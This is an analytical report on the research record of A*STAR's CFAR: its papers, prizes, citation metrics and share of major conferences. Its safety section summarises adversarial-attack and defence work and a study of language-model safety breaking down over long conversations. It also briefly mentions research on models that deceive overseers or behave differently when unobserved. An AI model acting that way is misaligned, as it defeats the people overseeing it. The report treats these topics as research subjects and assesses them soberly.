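*SpecForge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training draft models, which are small models that learn to imitate a large one. The large model stays fixed during training and only supplies examples. SpecForge runs the large model on a system designed for fast text generation and trains the small model separately, while older code handled both in the same way. On eight high-end Nvidia chips, SpecForge trained a draft model for Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, 9.99 times faster than the official code for EAGLE-3, a leading type of draft model. The speedup was 4.31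 times for a smaller Qwen model, and 2.01 and 1.39 times for two Llama models.

The paper also comes with a set of trained draft models. Their best result is a 4.48-fold speedup in generating text with Llama-4-Scout on a coding test, compared with the same model without speculative decoding. A draft model that was already available gave a 3.31-fold speedup, so the new one is about 1.35 times faster. Gains vary widely. Another model sped up only 1.16-fold on a financial test, and on a conversation test the new draft models for two Llama models were slightly slower than the old ones. Each figure is the fastest result from several settings, so users who don't tune theirs may see smaller speedups.

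Ivor Tsang is the only one of SpecForge's 17 authors with an A\*STAR affiliation. A\*STAR's announcement names only nine of the authors and marks the first, Shenggui Li, as a current CFAR student, but the paper lists Li's affiliations as NTU and the SpecForge team.

### Safety and robustness

Much of CFAR's safety research concerns adversarial inputs, which are images or objects deliberately altered to fool a model. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label.

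*Self-Calibrated Consistency*, an ICML 2026 paper, defends models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text descriptions, against attacks. The defence needs no retraining and works while the model is in use, pushing it towards answers that stay consistent in meaning and across different views of the image. According to A\*STAR's summary, it made CLIP much more robust across 22 benchmarks without reducing its accuracy, and also worked on a medical version of the model. The breadth of the tests is encouraging, but many defences of this kind have failed once attackers adapted to them, so tests against such attackers matter more than the number of benchmarks. Du Jiawei is the only current CFAR staff member among the eight authors, and the first author is a former student.

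*Robust SuperAlignment* (NeurIPS 2025) applies a method from research on controlling advanced AI to robustness against adversarial inputs in models that handle images and text. The method trains a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and tests whether the strong model ends up better than the weaker one. It is one way to study "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A\*STAR's summary describes the paper's technique as the first to draw out robustness from a strong model without supervision. Despite its title, the paper is about robustness rather than alignment, since a model that resists doctored images perfectly can still pursue the wrong aims. The first author is a CFAR student, and Ong Yew Soon is the only staff member among the six authors.

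The share of CFAR's work that concerns safety depends on how safety is defined. The table counts a paper as safety work if, judging by A\*STAR's summary, its main subject is deliberate manipulation of AI systems, harmful output, making a model forget what it has learned, or watermarks that help trace an image. It leaves out papers on ordinary reliability, such as one on measuring a network's uncertainty.

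| Main subject | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using altered images or objects | 2 | 2 |
| Defences against such attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful output from language models | 0 | 2 |
| Forgetting and watermarking | 2 | 0 |
| Whether advanced AI pursues its developers' aims | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5 of 14 (36%)** | **5 of 28 (18%)** |

That makes 10 of 42 papers, or 24%. The share would be 14% counting only altered images and objects, or 26% with the uncertainty paper added. It halved between the two conferences only because the ICML list is twice as long. Much of this work depends on Zhang Jie, an author of five of the ten papers, and Guo Qing, an author of four, who has left the centre. Three of the papers list both.

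The attack papers are about finding weaknesses in systems such as depth sensing in self-driving cars. Publishing the papers helps developers find flaws before criminals do, but it can also help criminals.

None of the 42 papers is mainly about whether an advanced AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. Researchers study that question by, for example, testing whether models deceive their overseers or behave differently when they think no one is watching. The closest paper is probably an ICML 2026 study of how a language model's safety behaviour can break down over a long conversation. It examines whether safety training holds up under pressure from users, not whether a model has aims of its own.

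## Awards, citations and comparison with other institutions

CFAR's researchers have won best-paper prizes at several specialist conferences, but probably none at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or CVPR. A\*STAR announces even small successes. Its *Features*, which runs from late 2021 to the end of 2023, has a headline for third prize at the agency's own "makeathon", and the news headlines for 2026 include a poster award at an internal event. A best paper at one of the big conferences would surely have had a headline too, but neither set has one. Elsewhere in Singapore, NUS and Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory, produced one of the two main-track best papers at NeurIPS 2024.

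### Orals and paper prizes

The centre's best result at these conferences is probably an oral at ICLR 2024 for *Multisize Dataset Condensation*, by Yang He, Lingao Xiao, Joey Zhou and Ivor Tsang. Their method condenses a dataset into one small set whose subsets also train models well, so a device with little storage can keep only part of it. A\*STAR's old publications list also marks two earlier orals, both co-authored by Lim Joo Hwee. The ECCV 2022 oral was about telling mislabelled images from merely rare ones, and the AAAI 2023 oral was about counterfactual forecasting. A\*STAR stopped updating the list in 2024, so there may be later orals.

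The list marks none of CFAR's ten ICML 2024 papers as an oral, but this is weak evidence about their quality. ICML chose 144 of its 2,610 accepted papers as orals that year, or 5.5%. At that rate, a group of ten accepted papers would have had a 57% chance of including no orals.

The award most clearly attributable to CFAR is the best paper award at the 2024 Conference on Parsimony and Learning, a specialist meeting on simple and efficient models. All three authors, Pan Yuangang, Yao Yinghua and Tsang, worked at the centre, according to A\*STAR's *Best Paper Award at CPAL 2024*. Their method, PC-X, groups unlabelled data and gives each group a typical example that a person can inspect.

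CFAR researchers shared two other prizes with colleagues elsewhere. Li Bing, Zhou and Chen Zhenghua won best paper at IEEE SmartCity 2022 with two researchers from the Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R), then a sister institute, and two from Chinese universities. They used ordinary Wi-Fi signals to detect when an elderly person falls. A\*STAR's *IEEE SmartCity 2022 Best Paper Award* reports an average gain of 14.69 points in AUC-ROC over the best earlier methods when only 1% of the fall records had labels. On this measure, guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

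Cheston Tan, Samson Yu, Jenny Zhang and Duan Jiafei won the best application paper award at Ubiquitous Robots 2023 for *Good Time to Ask*. They trained a simulated robot to ask a person for help finding its way, without asking too often, and to cope when no help came. Of the four, only Tan and Yu had CFAR posts. A\*STAR calls the meeting a "notable mid-size robotics conference" (*Best Application Paper Award*, 2023).

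The best-known prize went to work that predates the centre. A\*STAR's *2023 IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation Outstanding Paper Award* (2022) recognises MFEA-II, a 2020 paper by Kavitesh Kumar Bali, Ong Yew Soon, Abhishek Gupta and Tan Puay Siew. The MFEA-II algorithm is part of Ong's work on solving several problems together, and it estimates as it runs how much the problems should share. Gupta was an adjunct member of CFAR by the time of the announcement. NTU's *2023 IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation Outstanding Paper Award* (2022) credits the paper to NTU and A\*STAR's manufacturing institute, SIMTech, and doesn't mention CFAR.

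Ong's NTU profile lists the same journal's award for 2013, 2019, 2023 and 2025. The 2019 award was for a 2016 paper and the 2023 award for a 2020 paper. If the 2025 award also came about three years after its paper, that paper is from around 2022, and it is the only one of the four winners that could be CFAR's.

### Competitions

In 2022 an international team won one task of the HANDS challenge at ECCV. The task was to work out the 3D pose of two hands from video taken by several cameras. The team calculated the pose directly from the 2D views, without training a model on 3D poses. A\*STAR's *International Team Wins HANDS Challenge Championship at ECCV 2022* lists eight members, including five at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and one, Zhou, at CFAR.

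The SingaX team came second in NeurIPS 2025's Embodied Agent Interface Challenge, in which a language model turns instructions into plans for a simulated robot. A\*STAR's *SingaX Team Wins Second Place in Embodied Agent Interface Challenge* reports that the team's average score was 84.32 and that 48 teams took part. EAI Challenge's *Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents* (2025) confirms that SingaX placed second, behind AxisTilted2. SingaX's system analysed its failures on practice tasks and rewrote its own instructions, without further training.

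The SingaX team, which placed second at the NeurIPS 2025 EAI Challenge, consisted of four PhD students with A\*STAR scholarships: Niu Xinyuan and Chen Zhiliang at NUS, and Vernon Toh and Li Yanchao at NTU. Nancy Chen and Liu Zhengyuan supervised them. Both supervisors now appear on CFAR's staff lists, but A\*STAR's page gives their affiliation only as A\*STAR. NUS Computing's *SingaX Team Places Second at NeurIPS 2025 EAI Challenge* names the four students but neither supervisor. The result is good for Singapore, but CFAR contributed supervision at most.

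### Personal honours and posts

The engineering society IEEE names at most 0.1% of its voting members Fellows each year. According to A\*STAR's *IEEE Fellow*, Tsang was made a Fellow for contributions to large-scale machine learning and transfer learning. A\*STAR announced the fellowship in January 2022, the month he became director, so he had done the work elsewhere.

Li Xiaoli became an IEEE Fellow at the start of 2024, and two parts of A\*STAR claimed the honour. A\*STAR's *2024 Newly Elevated Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) Fellow* describes Li as an investigator at CFAR. I2R's *Awards & Accolades* page describes Li as the head of an I2R department, with more than 320 papers and over 20,000 citations. Both descriptions can be true, since CFAR has always shared people with the institutes around it.

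Fellowships from Singapore's National Research Foundation are a better sign of what CFAR can attract, because they fund early-career researchers for five years of future work. Basura Fernando won one in the class of 2022, according to A\*STAR. A\*STAR's *NRF Fellowship* (2022) announced another for Zhang Mengmi, who studies why people find objects in a cluttered scene more efficiently than AI does. A list of fellows hosted by NUS places Zhang at I2R but gives a CFAR web address for Zhang. Fellows are also offered tenure-track university posts in Singapore, so the scheme may draw people away from the centre. By May 2025 Zhang was only an adjunct member.

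Some senior researchers hold conference posts that show their peers' trust. Nancy Chen was a programme chair of ICLR 2023, helping to run the reviewing for the whole conference. ICLR lists Chen's affiliation as I2R, but CFAR announced the post in September 2022, so Chen probably had some link with the centre well before 2026, when A\*STAR added Chen to its staff lists. Zhou has a similar post at IJCNN 2027.

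Tsang is now associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), one of the field's leading journals, and is responsible for its machine-learning papers. A\*STAR's *Professor Ivor Tsang Appointed Associate Editor-in-Chief of TPAMI* dates the appointment to April 2026, though A\*STAR didn't announce it until 28 August. The appointment recognises his editorial experience as well as his research.

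### Highly cited works

The most cited papers by CFAR's leaders are much older than the centre. The table lists Ong's three most cited papers as of 1 February 2024, taken from *Yew Soon Ong* (2024), a page on the citation-count site Exaly. The last column shows the average number of citations per year since publication.

| Paper | Year | Citations | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Lamarckian Learning in Memetic Algorithms* | 2004 | 575 | 29 |
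| *Multifactorial Evolution* | 2016 | 531 | 66 |
| *A Multi-Facet Survey on Memetic Computation* | 2011 | 491 | 38 |

Memetic algorithms combine evolution with local search, which improves each candidate solution between generations. In the 2004 paper, the algorithm learns which kind of local search suits the problem. *Multifactorial Evolution* introduced the idea behind MFEA-II and has been cited at more than twice the rate of the 2004 paper. It won the journal's 2019 award, and NTU (2018) places the team behind it in the university's own Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Research Lab.

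Ong's 284 papers had 14,781 citations and an h-index of 60, meaning that 60 of them had at least 60 citations each. The three most cited papers account for 11% of the total, so Ong's reputation doesn't rest on one or two highly cited papers. Google Scholar usually gives higher figures than services like Exaly because it also counts citations in theses and preprints.

Tsang's best-known work is also from before 2022. Transfer component analysis, which he published with three colleagues in 2011, represents data from two sources in a similar way so that a model trained on one works on the other. Co-teaching, from 2018, trains two networks together on data with some wrong labels. Each network passes the other only the examples on which its own error is low, because these are more likely to be labelled correctly. Xingrui Yu, now at CFAR, co-wrote the Co-teaching paper.

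CFAR's own publications list includes older work of this kind. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, a well-known AAAI 2020 paper that Zhou co-wrote, shows that swapping words for near-synonyms can fool text classifiers. It came out more than a year before the centre existed.

Papers with a genuine CFAR affiliation have had little time to collect citations. About 65% of those in A\*STAR's counts for the big three conferences date from 2025 or 2026. Surveys tend to be cited early, so *A Survey of Embodied AI*, a 2022 journal article by Duan Jiafei, Cheston Tan and three others, is a strong candidate for a high citation count among the older entries. However, its first version appeared online in March 2021, before A\*STAR set up the centre.

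### The "World's Top 2% Scientists" list

A\*STAR regularly announces which CFAR researchers are on the list that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team compile from Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's citation database. The 2025 edition covers more than 6 million researchers in 174 subfields, according to ESI, an energy research institute at NUS.

The team ranks people by a composite score with six ingredients: total citations, the h-index, a version of the h-index that adjusts for co-authors, and citations to papers on which the researcher is the sole author, the sole or first author, or the sole, first or last author. If *x* is a researcher's value on one ingredient and *m* is the highest value anyone has, that ingredient contributes

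ln(1 + *x*) / ln(1 + *m*),

and the score is the sum of all six. A researcher gets onto the list by being in the top 100,000 overall, with or without self-citations, or in the top 2% of a subfield, as HKMU's *Stanford's top 2% most highly cited scientists 2025* explains. One version of the list covers whole careers and another a single recent year. The single-year version still counts that year's citations to papers of any age.

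Because of the logarithms, new work barely changes an established researcher's score. For someone with 10,000 citations, 500 more from CFAR papers would raise the first ingredient by about half a percent.

A\*STAR posted the first of these announcements, *World's Top 2% Scientists List*, on 2 May 2022, when CFAR was a few months old. It named six people: Tsang, Ong, Fernando, Li Xiaoli, Lim Joo Hwee and Chen Zhenghua. Almost none of their citations can have come from CFAR papers.

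The number of names also depends on whom A\*STAR assigns to the centre. For 2023, A\*STAR's *World's Top 2% Scientists List* added Zhou, making seven. A\*STAR's *World's Top 2% Scientists 2024* lists five for the centre, with Guo Qing added and Li, Lim and Chen Zhenghua no longer included. Since career totals only grow, all three are unlikely to have fallen out of the top 2% in one year. A\*STAR more likely began counting them under another institute.

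Universities also count the same researchers as their own. NTU's *31 SPMS Researchers Among the World's Top 2% Scientists in 2025* (2025) lists Ong as a researcher in the university's School of Physical and Mathematical Sciences, although he is a professor of computer science.

Clarivate's Highly Cited Researchers, a more selective list, names people with several papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. It covers the past 11 years, so recent work counts for more than in a career total. A\*STAR's *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025* presents Ong, an adviser to CFAR and a full professor at NTU, as the centre's success. A\*STAR (2026) counts six researchers from the whole agency among the 6,802 names in the 2026 edition. It lists Ong under the new computing institute, IAIC.

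### CFAR's share of the conferences

ICML's rapid growth makes CFAR's rise from 10 papers to 28 less impressive than it looks. ICML (2026) reports 6,552 accepted papers out of 24,661 submissions. The 2025 total comes from the conference's email to authors, as quoted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, which also gives a total for 2024. The table compares these totals with CFAR's full count and its fractional count for listed staff.

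| ICML | All accepted papers | CFAR, full count | Share | CFAR, fractional count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,610 | 10 | 0.38% | 3.5 | 0.13% |
| 2025 | 3,260 | 16 | 0.49% | 4.2 | 0.13% |
| 2026 | 6,552 | 28 | 0.43% | 6.3 | 0.10% |

In full counts, CFAR's ICML papers increased 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2026, slightly more than the conference's 2.5-fold growth. CFAR's share of ICML papers rose in 2025 and fell in 2026. By the fractional count, CFAR grew more slowly than ICML, and its share is now more than a quarter smaller than in 2024. ICML's acceptance rate stayed at about 27%, so by that measure the conference did not grow by lowering its standards.

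The 2024 total is slightly uncertain. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 2,944 accepted papers, but it seems to include orals and spotlights twice, once under their own labels and once as posters. That figure would lower CFAR's 2024 share to 0.34%.

The decline is much clearer at NeurIPS. The conference accepted about 4,000 main-track papers in 2024 and 5,300 in 2025, while CFAR's count fell from 26 to 14, so its share dropped from about 0.6% to under 0.3%. Unless NeurIPS accepted fewer papers in 2026, CFAR's 11 that year make up at most 0.2% of the total.

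### Other institutions

The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which brings together research groups from the city's two large universities, had 72 main-track papers at ICML 2026. That's 1.1% of the conference and about two and a half times CFAR's total. MCML (2026) announced 88 papers, including 16 workshop papers.

MCML is also much bigger. CFAR's announcements that summer named 26 staff and 11 current students. At the same number of papers per person, about 95 people would be needed to produce 72 papers. MCML almost certainly has more people than that, since it has dozens of professors, many with several doctoral students. CFAR therefore probably publishes more papers per person when each paper is counted in full, even allowing for colleagues its announcements leave out. But CFAR's staff are a small share of the authors on its ICML papers, so MCML could easily rank higher if credit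 for each paper were divided among its authors.

With full counts, one person can also have more papers than an institution. Jianye Hao, a reinforcement-learning researcher in China, had 12 papers at ICML 2024 according to Paper Copilot, two more than CFAR.

Comparing CFAR with NUS and NTU is harder because they share some researchers. Full counting credits each joint paper to both sides, so CFAR's output can't be added to theirs as if it were a separate competitor. The same applies to A\*STAR as a whole, whose ICML total is at least 28, plus any papers its other institutes published without CFAR.

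Outside rankings are likely to miss much of CFAR's work. CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments, mainly covers universities, so Ong's papers count for NTU and the centre doesn't appear. Rankings that include government laboratories tend to list the parent body, A\*STAR, as a whole. Anyone ranking individual institutes would still have to choose between CFAR, I2R and IHPC for many authors. ICLR and the fellowship list both use I2R.
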